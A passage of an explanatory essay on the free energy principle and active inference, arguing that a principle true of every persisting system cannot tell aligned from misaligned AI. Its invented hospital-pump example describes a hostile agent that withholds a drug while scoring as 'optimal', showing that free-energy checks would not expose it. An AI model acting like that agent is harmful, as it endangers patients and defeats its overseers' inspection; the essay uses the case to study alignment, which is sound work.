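# Why principles true of every persisting system cannot tell aligned from misaligned AI

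## What is the free energy principle, and why look to it for an AI's values?

The free energy principle is a mathematical principle about persisting systems, meaning anything that keeps its boundary and its typical states for some time. According to its proponents, one can describe any such system, be it a cell, a person or a running AI agent, as if it were minimising a single quantity called variational free energy. Roughly, this quantity measures how badly a model of the world fits the signals that reach the system from outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced the principle about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain, and he and others have since extended it to all persisting systems. If they are right, it is a universal principle, meaning one that holds of every such system.

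Some researchers hope that a principle this general could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to the values and intentions of the people they affect. One objection is that if the principle is true of everything that persists, it is true of both a benevolent AI and a hostile one, so it can't be used to tell them apart and gives no reason to build the benevolent one. The strength of this objection depends on where an agent's goals enter the equations, which takes a little probability theory to explain.

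### Surprise and free energy

A household robot stands outside a bedroom. The person inside is either asleep or awake, and the robot's microphone registers either silence or noise. A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes (here, whether the person is asleep) produce observations (silence or noise). It is early evening, so the model for this example starts with a probability of 0.2 that the person is asleep and 0.8 that the person is awake. This starting distribution is the prior. The model also gives silence a probability of 0.9 if the person is asleep and 0.1 if awake.

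Now the microphone registers silence. The model's total probability for silence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, so here it is −ln 0.26, or 1.347 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An observation with probability 1 has zero surprise, and an observation with probability 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9 nats. Many papers call this quantity "surprisal" to distinguish it from the feeling of surprise.

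Summing over two hidden states is easy. With many unknowns it soon becomes impossible: 80 of them, each with ten possible values, call for a sum of 10^80 terms, about the number of electrons in the universe, according to de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*. Variational free energy is a way round the sum. One picks a guess q, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states s, and computes for the observation o:

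F = complexity − accuracy

complexity = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s) ]

accuracy = Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

Accuracy is the average log probability of the observation under the guess. Complexity measures how far the guess has moved from the prior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. The KL divergence between two probability distributions over the same possibilities is the average of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, weighted by the first distribution. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. For a fifty-fifty guess and a prior of 0.2 and 0.8, the complexity is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223 nats.

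Three guesses about the silent bedroom give these values, in nats:

| Guessed probability of "asleep" | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the prior, unchanged) | 0.000 | −1.863 | 1.863 | 0.516 |
| 0.50 | 0.223 | −1.204 | 1.427 | 0.080 |
| 0.69 (the answer from Bayes' rule) | 0.566 | −0.781 | 1.347 | 0.000 |

The last column is also a KL divergence, between the guess and the answer that Bayes' rule gives. Because a KL divergence is never negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprise, whatever the guess. A program that keeps adjusting its guess to lower the free energy therefore moves towards the Bayesian answer without computing the impossible sum. Statisticians used the method for this purpose before anyone applied it to life in general.

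Free energy here gets its name from a formal likeness to quantities in physics that are also an expected energy minus an entropy, but it does not concern heat or work. Its entropy is the spread of the system's beliefs about the outside world, not the disorder of the system itself.

### From existing to minimising

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) connect the bound on surprise to staying in existence. They ask, "if things exist, what must they do?", whereas many theories in biology address what things must do in order to exist. Their answer starts by defining a thing as something with a boundary and characteristic states to which it keeps returning.

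The boundary is defined statistically, as a set of states called a Markov blanket. Once the state of the blanket is known, learning more about the outside of the system gives no further information about the inside. The blanket's sensory states carry influence inwards, and its active states carry influence outwards. On Friston and colleagues' reading, a single cell's sensory states are those of its surface membrane, and its active states are those of the protein filaments beneath the membrane, which move the cell. For the robot, the sensory states might be the microphone signal and the active states the motor commands.

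The derivation then runs as follows, in de Vries's summary. Suppose that the states of a system and its surroundings fluctuate randomly, but that the overall probability distribution over those states stays the same through time. The motion then splits into two components. One circulates among equally probable states, and the other pushes towards more probable ones. Add the Markov blanket, and the internal and active states can respond only to the blanket and to one another, never directly to the outside. Leaving the circulating component aside, what remains is

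rate of change of internal and active states ∝ −(gradient of surprise)

The system's internal states and actions tend to change in ways that reduce surprise. When a person's temperature drifts from 37 degrees, shivering or sweating tends to bring it back.

The theory brings in beliefs by treating each internal state as encoding a probability distribution over what lies outside the system. Under this interpretation, the downhill motion is also a descent on variational free energy, and the system looks as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations. As De Vries acknowledges, the dynamics do not require this interpretation, so careful statements of the principle include the words "as if".

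The bedroom example measured surprise against a model written by a programmer. The derivation instead uses the system's own long-run distribution of states as the generative model, so "unsurprising" comes to mean "typical of this system". For example, a state that is very improbable for a trout may be ordinary for a cat.

Friston and colleagues describe the principle as "(almost) tautological", and critics have since used the phrase against it. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which lets a physicist who knows the particulars compute a ball's path but is no guide to throwing one. Similarly, the free energy principle yields predictions about a particular organism or machine only once somebody has specified its generative model, and they hold that experiments can refute that specification, not the principle itself.

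### Active inference and the score for plans

The free energy principle describes systems that already exist. Active inference is a theory and design method in which an agent perceives and acts by minimising free energy. To build such an agent, an engineer writes down a generative model, chooses a form for the agent's beliefs, and runs an algorithm that does the minimising.

The method treats action as a second way of removing a mismatch between model and world. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit illustrates this with a cup of tea. Suppose I predict that I will be holding a cup in a few seconds, but my hand is empty. I could correct the prediction, or I could make it true by picking up the cup. Kulveit says neuroscientists now largely accept that brains predict their sensory inputs, but still debate whether the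 same machinery guides action. He also wonders whether extending the idea to all living things is too ambitious.

Whether the principle is true and whether the method works are separate questions. De Vries describes a "high road" to active inference, which starts from the physics of self-organising systems, and a "low road", which starts from probability theory and the practical need for approximate inference. An engineer who takes the low road can build a working robot without believing anything about cells or candle flames. The principle might also be true of every cell and flame even if robots built by the method perform badly.

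Planning needs one more quantity, because the observations that a plan will bring have not arrived yet. Expected free energy, usually written G, is the score that an active inference agent gives to a possible course of action, and lower is better:

G(plan) = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ q(s | plan) ln [ q(s | plan) / p*(s) ]

ambiguity = the average uncertainty about observations, given the states that the plan is expected to bring about

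The risk term is the KL divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones. q(s | plan) is what the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and p*(s) is the preference distribution, whose probabilities encode which states the agent aims at. Some versions of the method place the preferences on observations instead of states. Researchers also call these preferences "prior preferences" because they take the place of a prior belief in the mathematics. An active inference agent aims at a state by assigning it a high probability in advance, then acts to make that probability accurate.

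Later that night, the person has fallen asleep and the hall needs vacuuming. The robot's designer has given "asleep" a preferred probability of 0.9 and "awake" 0.1. If the robot vacuums now, its model predicts an even chance that the person wakes up, so the risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats. If it waits, the model predicts "asleep" with probability 0.95, and the risk falls to 0.017. Ambiguity is also lower if the robot waits. In a quiet hall the microphone is right nine times in ten, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.325 nats. With the vacuum cleaner running, the microphone is no more accurate than a coin flip, and the uncertainty rises to 0.693. Risk and ambiguity add up to 1.204 nats for vacuuming and 0.342 for waiting.

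In de Vries's version, the agent then gives each plan a probability proportional to e^−G, adjusted for habits and for how far the plan departs from past experience. Without those adjustments, waiting gets about 70 per cent. Depending on the design, the agent either takes the most probable plan or draws one at random according to these probabilities. This preference distribution does not include a clean floor, so nothing in the score favours vacuuming. A designer who wants clean floors has to add them to the preferences.

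Friston and colleagues derive the score from the principle for what they call precise particles, systems whose own states undergo almost no random fluctuation. They suggest that living organisms may belong to this class. In their derivation, the preference distribution is the distribution of external events that characterises the life of that kind of system, so nobody chooses it.

### The case for building alignment on the principle

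*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) defines AI alignment as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that fit human values and intentions. A system that does not behave this way is misaligned. To align a system, its builders need normative guidance, meaning information about what ought to be done or built rather than about what happens. Friston and colleagues use "normative" in a different sense when they call the free energy principle a normative account of self-organisation. They mean that it describes behaviour as optimal given a model, which leaves open whether the model embodies good aims.

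Kulveit gives the most modest reason to look to the free energy principle for help with alignment. He thinks our chances of aligning AI would be better if we had something like a "physics of intelligent systems" rather than a collection of heuristics and empirical experience. Physics lets engineers calculate how a bridge will behave before they build it, and anyone responsible for a powerful AI would like to be able to do the same.

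Much of the theory's appeal is its breadth. A conventional robot may combine modules for vision, planning and motor control with an algorithm for learning, each with its own objective. Active inference puts all of these under one account. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), a paper on alignment and cognitive diversity, takes active inference as its reference point because the theory includes action while keeping that unity. And since the principle refers to boundaries and typical states, not to any particular machinery, its concepts should still apply when the architecture changes. Kulveit and his co-authors have tried them on large language models, treating a model's training text as its sensory input and its output as its actions. They found that the concepts fit only partly, because the models of the time changed the world through their output, but the consequences fed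 back into their learning slowly or not at all.

A second attraction is that such an agent's beliefs are explicit. De Vries contrasts an agent that has only a number for "novelty" with one that keeps a full probability distribution over the state of the world. The novelty number can show that something is uncertain, but not what. With a full distribution, an overseer could in principle look up the robot's belief and find "asleep, 0.69". *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) emphasizes this advantage. It argues that current methods of understanding AI are reactive, so misalignment may be discovered only after harmful behaviour, and it proposes active inference as a foundation for general AI that is transparent from the start and "intrinsically safe".

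However, the free energy principle is too broad to guarantee that an agent's model is interpretable. Da Costa and colleagues want agents whose models consist of interpretable parts, such as simple linear motions that the model switches between to approximate complicated ones. They note that representing the motions with neural networks instead would probably make the models harder to interpret. The interpretability therefore comes from the engineer's choice of model. A large neural network might satisfy the free energy principle as well as any other persisting system and still be opaque.

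Da Costa and colleagues also argue that expected free energy makes an agent cautious. The risk term weights each outcome by its predicted probability, so it becomes very large when a plan is likely to lead to an outcome that the preference distribution marks as nearly impossible. If the designer lowers the preferred probability of waking the person from 0.1 to 0.001, the risk of vacuuming rises from 0.511 to 2.761 nats. A plan that misses some of the preferred outcomes but avoids the bad ones has a far lower risk. The ambiguity term favours gathering information before acting, and their example is an assistant that asks clarifying questions about a request before carrying it out. By contrast, an agent that maximises average reward will accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough gain. An agent that minimises expected free energy is cautious about whatever its preference distribution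 marks as improbable.

In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training agents, a designer writes a formula called the reward function that scores what the agent does. It is notoriously hard to find a formula that produces the desired behaviour in every situation a machine may meet, a difficulty De Vries calls the "reward function problem". In the standard set-up, the agent also has no principled way to question whether its reward is the right one. Active inference has no separate reward. The quantity the agent minimises has the same form for every task, and the agent's aims are part of its generative model, where it can in principle revise them in the light of evidence like any other belief. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites a growing number of experiments in which such agents solve standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, often about as well as the usual algorithms.

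Several groups have based plans for AI on these ideas. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a 2022 roadmap by Friston and many co-authors, describes a path from present-day AI to a "shared" intelligence of people and machines. Da Costa and colleagues propose agents that learn what people prefer as part of learning about the world. Roman Leventov, an independent researcher on agency and alignment, doubts that goals are the right thing to align. In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, he argues that goals matter much less in active inference than predictions of future states and the plans built on them.

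There is still little practical evidence for the approach. De Vries thinks the theoretical case is solid but calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated", because most of the claimed advantages have appeared only in small experiments. Da Costa and colleagues point to AXIOM, a system built on related ideas that learned arcade games within 10,000 steps of play, but they describe their own alignment proposals as conceptual and say that agents able to carry them out do not yet exist. Even in theory, the approach does not fully avoid hand-made rewards, since De Vries assumes that the practitioner specifies the preference model along with the rest of the generative model, and that the agent learns some of the parameters.

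## Why would a principle that holds for every persisting system fail to tell helpful AI from hostile AI?

Even if people have to supply an agent's preferences by hand, the free energy principle might still help them check the result. An inspector could ask whether a finished AI conforms to the principle and take a yes as a good sign. The trouble is that a hostile AI would get a yes too. In steps, the argument goes like this:

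1. The free energy principle holds of every persisting system.
2. Some persisting AI systems, actual or possible, are aligned and others are misaligned.
3. So the principle holds of aligned and misaligned AI systems alike.
4. Nobody can tell two kinds of system apart by a property that both have.
5. So nobody can use the principle alone to tell aligned AI from misaligned AI.
6. A reason to build one system rather than another has to rest on some difference between them.
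7. So the principle alone gives no reason to build an aligned AI rather than a misaligned one.

Premise 1 of the objection comes from the principle's own proponents. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* offers some support for it in the case of AI, using the complete class theorem from statistics. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. According to the theorem, for any admissible rule and its cost function there is a generative model, with prior beliefs, under which the rule's decisions are the best a Bayesian could make. The paper concludes that every neural network in the class it covers implicitly minimises variational free energy. The theorem applies both to a cost function that is low when patients recover and to one that is low when they die.

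Critics also complain that no observation of any system could refute the free energy principle, but the argument above doesn't depend on that complaint. Conservation of energy can be refuted, since a machine that put out more energy than it took in would violate it. Yet helpful and harmful machines both conserve energy, so an inspector who confirms that a robot does so learns nothing about its aims. Likewise, an experiment that could refute the free energy principle would answer the critics' complaint without showing that the principle can tell helpful AI from hostile AI. If no possible system could refute the principle, however, it would be true of all possible systems and couldn't distinguish between any of them. Whether the principle is irrefutable, or even universal, is disputed.

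### The odds do not move

Bayes' rule makes the failure to classify exact. Suppose an inspector believes that four in five of the AI systems on offer are aligned, which is odds of 4 to 1. The inspector then learns that a particular system conforms to the principle. The new odds are

odds after = odds before × P(conforms | aligned) / P(conforms | misaligned)

Suppose the odds that a system is aligned are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Learning that it conforms to a principle multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an aligned system conforms divided by the probability that a misaligned one does. If every persisting system conforms, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Repeating the check makes no difference, because the ratio is 1 each time. By contrast, a test that 90 per cent of aligned systems and 30 per cent of misaligned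 systems pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, so passing it would raise the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent.

The calculation works even if the principle has exceptions. If the principle held for only 95 per cent of AI systems, the ratio would still be 1 as long as the exceptions were equally common among aligned and misaligned systems. Finding a few systems that break the principle therefore wouldn't make it a test of alignment unless aligned and misaligned systems broke it at different rates.

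### Two agents on one pump

In an invented example, either of two software agents can control a hospital pump that delivers a drug. The agents run the same active inference algorithm, read the same monitor and have the same model of what the drug does. Both predict that the patient will be stable with probability 0.95 after action A, giving the correct dose, and with probability 0.05 after action B, withholding the drug. They differ only in their preference distributions. One designer gave "patient stable" a preferred probability of 0.9, and the other gave it 0.1.

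For the agent that prefers a stable patient, the risk terms of the two actions come out as

risk of A = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.9) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) = 0.017 nats

risk of B = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.9) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.1) = 1.99 nats

For the other agent the same sums give the reverse:

| Preferred probability of "patient stable" | Risk of A (give the drug) | Risk of B (withhold it) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 1.99 |
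| 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.017 |

If the monitor is equally reliable after either action, ambiguity adds the same amount to every entry and doesn't change the probability of either action. An agent that draws its action with probability proportional to e^−G will give the drug about 88 per cent of the time if it prefers a stable patient, and withhold it about 88 per cent of the time if it prefers an unstable one. Both agents minimise their own expected free energy equally well.

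The general formulas can describe either a helpful or a hostile agent. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a drinker at a pub whose goals are 0.75 for hot chocolate and 0.25 for Guinness, and who so would choose hot chocolate three times in four. With the numbers swapped, the drinker would usually order Guinness, using the same kind of inference.

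The agent withholding the drug can do so while understanding that the patient is suffering. It predicts the patient's decline as accurately as the other agent does, and it needs that accuracy to bring the decline about. Moutoussis and colleagues describe something similar in people with psychopathy, who can infer that another person is suffering but cannot treat that suffering as something to avoid.

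### Free energy comes in degrees

A defender of the principle could accept all this but reply that some systems might reach lower free energy than others, even if every persisting system minimises it. If aligned systems reached lower values, an inspector could identify them by measuring free energy instead of only checking that a system minimises it.

However, a low expected free energy marks a good fit between an agent and its own model, and a competent hostile agent can have that too. If we lower the hostile pump agent's preferred probability of "patient stable" from 0.1 to 0.05, it scores better than the benevolent agent. Withholding the drug then produces exactly the distribution it prefers, so its risk falls to zero, against 0.017 nats for the benevolent agent. A well-meaning agent with a weaker drug, one that stabilises the patient only 60 per cent of the time, has a risk of 0.311 nats.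 Ranking these three agents by expected free energy would rate the one that is worst for the patient as the best.

Researchers who use active inference to study mental illness rely on this feature of the theory. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, write that a person can go wrong either by reasoning badly from a good model of the world or by reasoning perfectly from a bad one. To study the difference, they use a game in which players are offered between 9 and 35 pence and may wait for an offer of 80 pence. The longer a player waits, the less likely the higher offer becomes and the more likely the player is to lose the first one.

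The researchers fitted a separate generative model to each player's choices. Players whose models implied greater confidence that waiting would pay off took the small offer less often and held out longer. A player who holds out too long loses money but may still be reasoning correctly from overconfident beliefs. Schwartenbeck and colleagues then simulated addictive choices by changing the prior beliefs, on the hypothesis that inference itself is intact. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* calls the general phenomenon "Bayes Optimal Pathology".

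The measurement could still be useful for detecting malfunctions. Moutoussis and colleagues note that although any behaviour can look like optimal inference under *some* set of priors and utilities, certain conditions, probably including dementia and drug-induced psychosis, do involve broken inference. A hospital might likewise learn from a sudden poor fit that its pump controller has malfunctioned, but the measurement wouldn't expose a hostile controller that was working perfectly.

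The inspector can separate the two pump agents by scoring both agents' plans against the benevolent agent's preferences. Giving the drug then scores 0.017 and withholding it scores 1.99. But by choosing that standard, the inspector has already decided that patients should be stable. If the inspector used the other agent's preference distribution as the standard, the same procedure would reject the benevolent agent.

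### Looking for a counterexample

The principle might still favour benevolence in some less direct way that the two invented agents don't show. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, gives a quick test for such claims. Byrnes takes the principle's underlying premises to be roughly that a thing regulates its internal conditions and keeps its body intact. If someone says the principle implies that organisms do X, the test is to look for a very simple system that meets those premises and doesn't do X. If there is one, the claim is wrong.

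A principle that holds for every persisting system can't imply that a system treats other beings well, because some systems persist by harming others. A tapeworm keeps its boundary and its typical states by absorbing food from the gut of an animal that would be better off without it, and a spider does the same by eating flies.

Persistence together with intelligence, which tapeworms lack, does not guarantee benevolence either, because people are intelligent and some of them lack remorse. Prosser, Friston and colleagues (2018) report in *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* that psychopathy affects about 1 per cent of the general population and is stable across life stages. They model two of its traits, lack of remorse and self-aggrandisement, within active inference itself.

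Prosser and colleagues attribute the traits to *abnormal* inference. In their model, the traits come from false beliefs about the self that protect the person from feelings of shame and worthlessness. If that is right, some human callousness may come from a mistake that better reasoning could correct. That wouldn't show that all callousness does, and the hostile pump agent has no self-image to be mistaken about.

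Byrnes's test can show that the principle doesn't *imply* benevolence, but it leaves open whether certain kinds of persisting systems, in certain surroundings, tend to be benevolent. Such a tendency would be a fact about those systems and surroundings. A commenter on Byrnes's post makes the point with Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of the laws of motion. It would be nonsense to say that stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics", because the mechanics applies to everything and only certain objects burn hydrogen. Williams (2020), in *Is the Brain an Organ for Prediction Error Minimization?*, raises a similar problem for neuroscience. Some researchers justify the hypothesis that the brain minimises prediction error by presenting it as a case of what all self-organising systems do. Williams argues that this justification fails because the two claims use "minimise"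 in fundamentally different senses.

### Natural selection and utility have the same gap

The theory of natural selection covers kind and cruel creatures alike. In *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), Huxley objected to drawing moral lessons from it: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He thought evolution might explain how our good and evil tendencies arose, but that it gives us no better reason than we had before to prefer the good ones. He partly blamed the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best" but only means best adapted to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. "Optimal" can mislead in the same way in active inference, where even the agent that withholds the drug is optimal by its own model.

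A closer parallel comes from the theory of rational choice. Some people argue that an advanced AI will pursue goals because a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, since one can always give the value 1 to the exact sequence of things the agent does and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* puts the argument, every behaviour maximises some utility function, but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The argument about alignment has the same form: every persisting system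 minimises free energy, but not every persisting system is benevolent, so minimising free energy doesn't make a system benevolent. The comment accepts Shah's logic but holds that it misses an important connection between coherent choice and goals, and AI Impacts, too, thinks there is a real pressure towards goal-directedness. Even if they are right, that pressure doesn't make the goals benevolent. The free energy principle and expected utility theory are also closely related mathematically. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* shows that one can replace an agent's cost function with suitable prior beliefs and get the same behaviour.

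### From "is" to "ought"

The principle fails to guide a builder because it doesn't distinguish helpful AI from hostile AI. Even a principle that did would not be enough, because the choice between them also depends on what the builder wants. A perfect test for poisonous mushrooms is equally useful to a cook and a poisoner, who would use it to pick different mushrooms.

The general point goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In a paragraph of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he observed that writers on morality would reason for a while about what is the case and then, without warning, start to write about what ought to be. He wanted them to explain how the second kind of statement could follow from the first, which seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

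Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), reads this as a point about logic: the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything that isn't in the premises. The logician Arthur Prior showed that this isn't strictly true. For example, "the pump is on" entails "either the pump is on or it ought to heal people". But the second half is vacuous, because the argument would be just as valid with "it ought to kill people" in its place. Pigden therefore adopts a slightly weaker rule, that nothing appears *non-vacuously* in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it was in the premises.

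This matters for active inference because many of its terms sound like "ought". Da Costa and colleagues explain that an agent's generative model describes how things should behave from the agent's perspective. Both pump agents have such a model, and in one agent's model the patient "should" deteriorate. Schwartenbeck and colleagues note that this kind of inference can describe how agents behave rather than how they should.

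Hume's point doesn't show that morality is a matter of opinion or that facts have no bearing on it. Pigden notes that Hume defined virtue by facts about what people approve of when they are informed and unbiased. A definition can connect facts to a moral conclusion, just as the meaning of "bachelor" lets us infer "Fritz has no wife" from "Fritz is a bachelor". So a defender of the principle could try defining a good system as one that minimises free energy. "This system is good" would then follow from a fact about the system, but it would follow for both pump agents. To favour only the one that gives the drug, the defender needs a premise such as "a pump controller ought to keep patients stable", and anyone with that premise can choose between the agents without mentioning free energy.

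## Is the principle a tautology, and does it hold for every system?

The objection that the free energy principle can't be used to distinguish helpful AI from hostile AI assumes that the principle holds for every persisting system. Some critics say it holds for every system only because it is empty, while others say it is false of many systems, possibly including brains. An empty principle couldn't help distinguish the two kinds of AI, but a principle with exceptions might, if it held for one kind and not the other.

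### Are some tautologies worth having?

A tautology is a statement that is true whatever the world is like. Friston has not denied that the principle is one. "The tautology here is deliberate", he and two co-authors wrote in a passage that *First principles in the life sciences* (Colombo and Wright, 2018) quotes. They compared it to natural selection, where I am here because I have adaptive fitness, and I have adaptive fitness because I am here.

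Colombo and Wright call the principle's status "muddled", since proponents have also described it as a law of nature, an imperative, a postulate and an axiom. It can't be an axiom in the usual sense, because its proponents derive it from other statements. That derivation relies heavily on definitions. If "adaptive" behaviour means behaviour that keeps average surprise low, then adaptive systems keep their surprise low by definition. The definition is also doubtful, because an example from the neuroscientists Gershman and Daw suggests it would require the first amphibian to leave the water to dive back in. Some formulations of the principle cover only brains and others cover all living things. Only the broadest, which includes social networks and artefacts, can be applied to AI.

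Byrnes, in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, thinks a tautology can still be useful, since every proven theorem of mathematics is one. Noether's theorem, for example, shows that whenever the laws of physics have a symmetry, a matching quantity stays constant. The laws are the same in every direction, so a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum. A physicist could prove this about the molecule without using the theorem, but the proof would be much like that of the theorem itself, so there would be no point in avoiding it. Mathematical trivia is just as true, but it never comes up unless someone raises it. Byrnes counts the free energy principle as trivia because he has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that wasn't easier to discuss without it.

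A thermostat illustrates Byrnes's point. It can be described as predicting that the room will stay at 20 degrees and switching on the heater to make the prediction come true, but its behavior is easier to work out if one thinks of it as a feedback loop. If the spring inside it is sticky, the temperature will swing more widely. If two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts, the heater will run only when both are cold. These conclusions are harder to reach by starting from predictions and surprise. This argument is about convenience and rests partly on Byrnes's own experience of designing control systems, so it leaves open whether the principle is more helpful for messier systems that nobody designed by hand.

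*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint, argues that every outcome is counted as evidence for the principle, and that the principle has produced no novel, testable predictions about brains or behaviour. It calls for the principle's "immediate retirement" as a scientific framework.

Leventov had already offered a possible counterexample in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). In an experiment called DishBrain, researchers grew human and rodent neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simulated game of Pong. They applied ideas from active inference, and the cultures appeared to learn within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions. Leventov finds the result hard to explain without the theory, though he accepts that this should be possible. I think DishBrain is some evidence for a theory of how neurons learn. It does not test the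 principle, because if the cultures had learned nothing, a proponent could have said that they were minimising free energy under a different generative model.

### Testable models from an untestable principle

Proponents largely accept this, and they defend the principle mainly by comparing it to the principle of least action (or stationary action). Physicists compute a number called the action for each path an object might take between two points. The object takes a path where small changes leave the action almost unchanged. If the formula for a system's action gives wrong predictions, physicists change the formula and keep the principle. Proponents have built a physics called "Bayesian mechanics" on the free energy principle, and Leventov quotes a paper on it that draws the same distinction between a principle and the testable theories scientists develop with it.

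Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, agree that no experiment can refute the free energy principle, but they don't think it is closely analogous to least action. Mathematics guarantees that paths of stationary action obey certain equations. That real objects move along such paths is a further, empirical claim, which could have been false. Some dynamical systems have no least-action description, and physicists have so far found none for many processes that dissipate energy. The free energy principle includes no comparable empirical claim. It offers a way to interpret a system's behaviour as inference if the system has a steady state and a Markov blanket.

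Millidge and colleagues therefore think Noether's theorem is the closer comparison, since it also links one mathematical structure to another. Byrnes used this theorem as an example of a tautology worth having. They are more hopeful than Byrnes that the free energy principle will prove useful in the same way, but say it is too early to tell.

A physicist can't use Noether's theorem to work out what an object conserves without facts about that object. The theorem applies to both a planet circling a star and a swinging pendulum, but only the planet keeps its angular momentum, because the pull on it always points at the star, while the pull on the pendulum always points down. If the free energy principle were as fruitful as Noether's theorem, it might help us work out the consequences of an AI's generative model, but any difference between a helpful AI and a hostile one would already have to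 be in their models.

According to Millidge and colleagues, the principle can't be used to forecast a system's behaviour, because one has to know the system's dynamics before writing down its free energy. It can be used for design, though. An engineer picks the long-run distribution that a system should settle into, and the mathematics gives dynamics that lead there. This could be valuable, but the method would work equally well for either of the two hospital pump agents, depending on whether the engineer specifies "patient stable" 90 per cent of the time or 10.

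A different defence treats the principle as a definition. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy sees it as an analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, likewise remark that a good tautology is a good starting point for a definition. The definition of a triangle is unfalsifiable too, but that isn't a flaw, and much of geometry follows from it. This seems to me a reasonable answer to the charge of emptiness, but it also supports the alignment objection, because a hostile AI that keeps itself running is a self-organising system by the same definition as a friendly one.

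In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston explains that the "as if" in statements of the principle expresses a mathematical equivalence, which lets us read the activity of any brain, at a suitable scale, as inference. He compares this to astronomers treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. That description is exact at their scale, but anyone who wants to land on the moon needs to know where the craters are. Similarly, it may be exactly true that an AI minimises free energy under *some* generative model, but someone inspecting the AI needs to know which model.

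Leventov's case for the principle is more practical. We don't know whether the first AI with general human-level abilities will be a reinforcement learning agent, a transformer (the architecture behind large language models) or a swarm of simpler systems, or how its design will change later. The principle's vocabulary doesn't depend on the design, and Leventov knows of few others that come from physics and are equally general. The charge of emptiness doesn't affect this argument, because even an empty principle could supply a good vocabulary. A shared vocabulary would let researchers ask the same questions about very different AI systems, though they would still have to study each system to answer them.

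### One name for two claims

Much of the argument over whether the free energy principle is empty comes from using one name for two claims. One is that we can describe every persisting system as minimising free energy. The other is that brains contain machinery that predicts sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. The first claim is close to a necessary truth, so it implies very little about how anything works. The second would be a major discovery, but it could be false. Williams criticises neuroscientists for using "minimise" in two senses and so moving from one claim to the other.

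Byrnes accepts the claim about brains for the cortex but rejects extending it to everything else, including the brainstem circuit that regulates the heartbeat. Millidge and colleagues are more sympathetic to the principle, but they too think that the brain theories it has inspired don't depend on it or provide evidence for it.

Byrnes also compares the thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The supercomputer produces a signal now that approximates a different signal later, which is what "prediction" normally means. The thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense that it tends to bring one about. If we use the same word for both, we lose sight of the cortex's ability to build a model of the world and consult it when making plans, which the thermostat lacks.

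It is easy to make the same mistake about alignment. An agent built to use active inference may ask clarifying questions, but this doesn't follow from the principle, which also covers thermostats. The claim that a particular AI plans by active inference is substantive and needs evidence. Even if it were true, that wouldn't show whether the AI is aligned, since both pump agents plan by active inference.

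### A gap in the original proof

The case against the principle's universality begins with its mathematics. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston argued that any system with a Markov blanket and a stable long-run distribution will appear to perform Bayesian inference. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found that this argument fails in several places.

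The argument divides the system and its surroundings into external states ψ, sensory states s, active states a and internal states λ. It writes p* for their long-run distribution. Then it goes as follows:

1. Rewrite the motion of all the states in terms of the slope of the surprise, −ln p*.
2. Rewrite the motion of the internal and active states so that each group responds only to the slope in its own direction.
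3. Let each internal state encode a belief q(ψ | λ) about the external states, and assert that the motion is also a descent on free energy.
4. Infer that the gap between this belief and the correct Bayesian belief has zero slope.
5. Infer that the gap itself is zero.
6. Conclude that the internal states appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference.

The free energy in step 3 is

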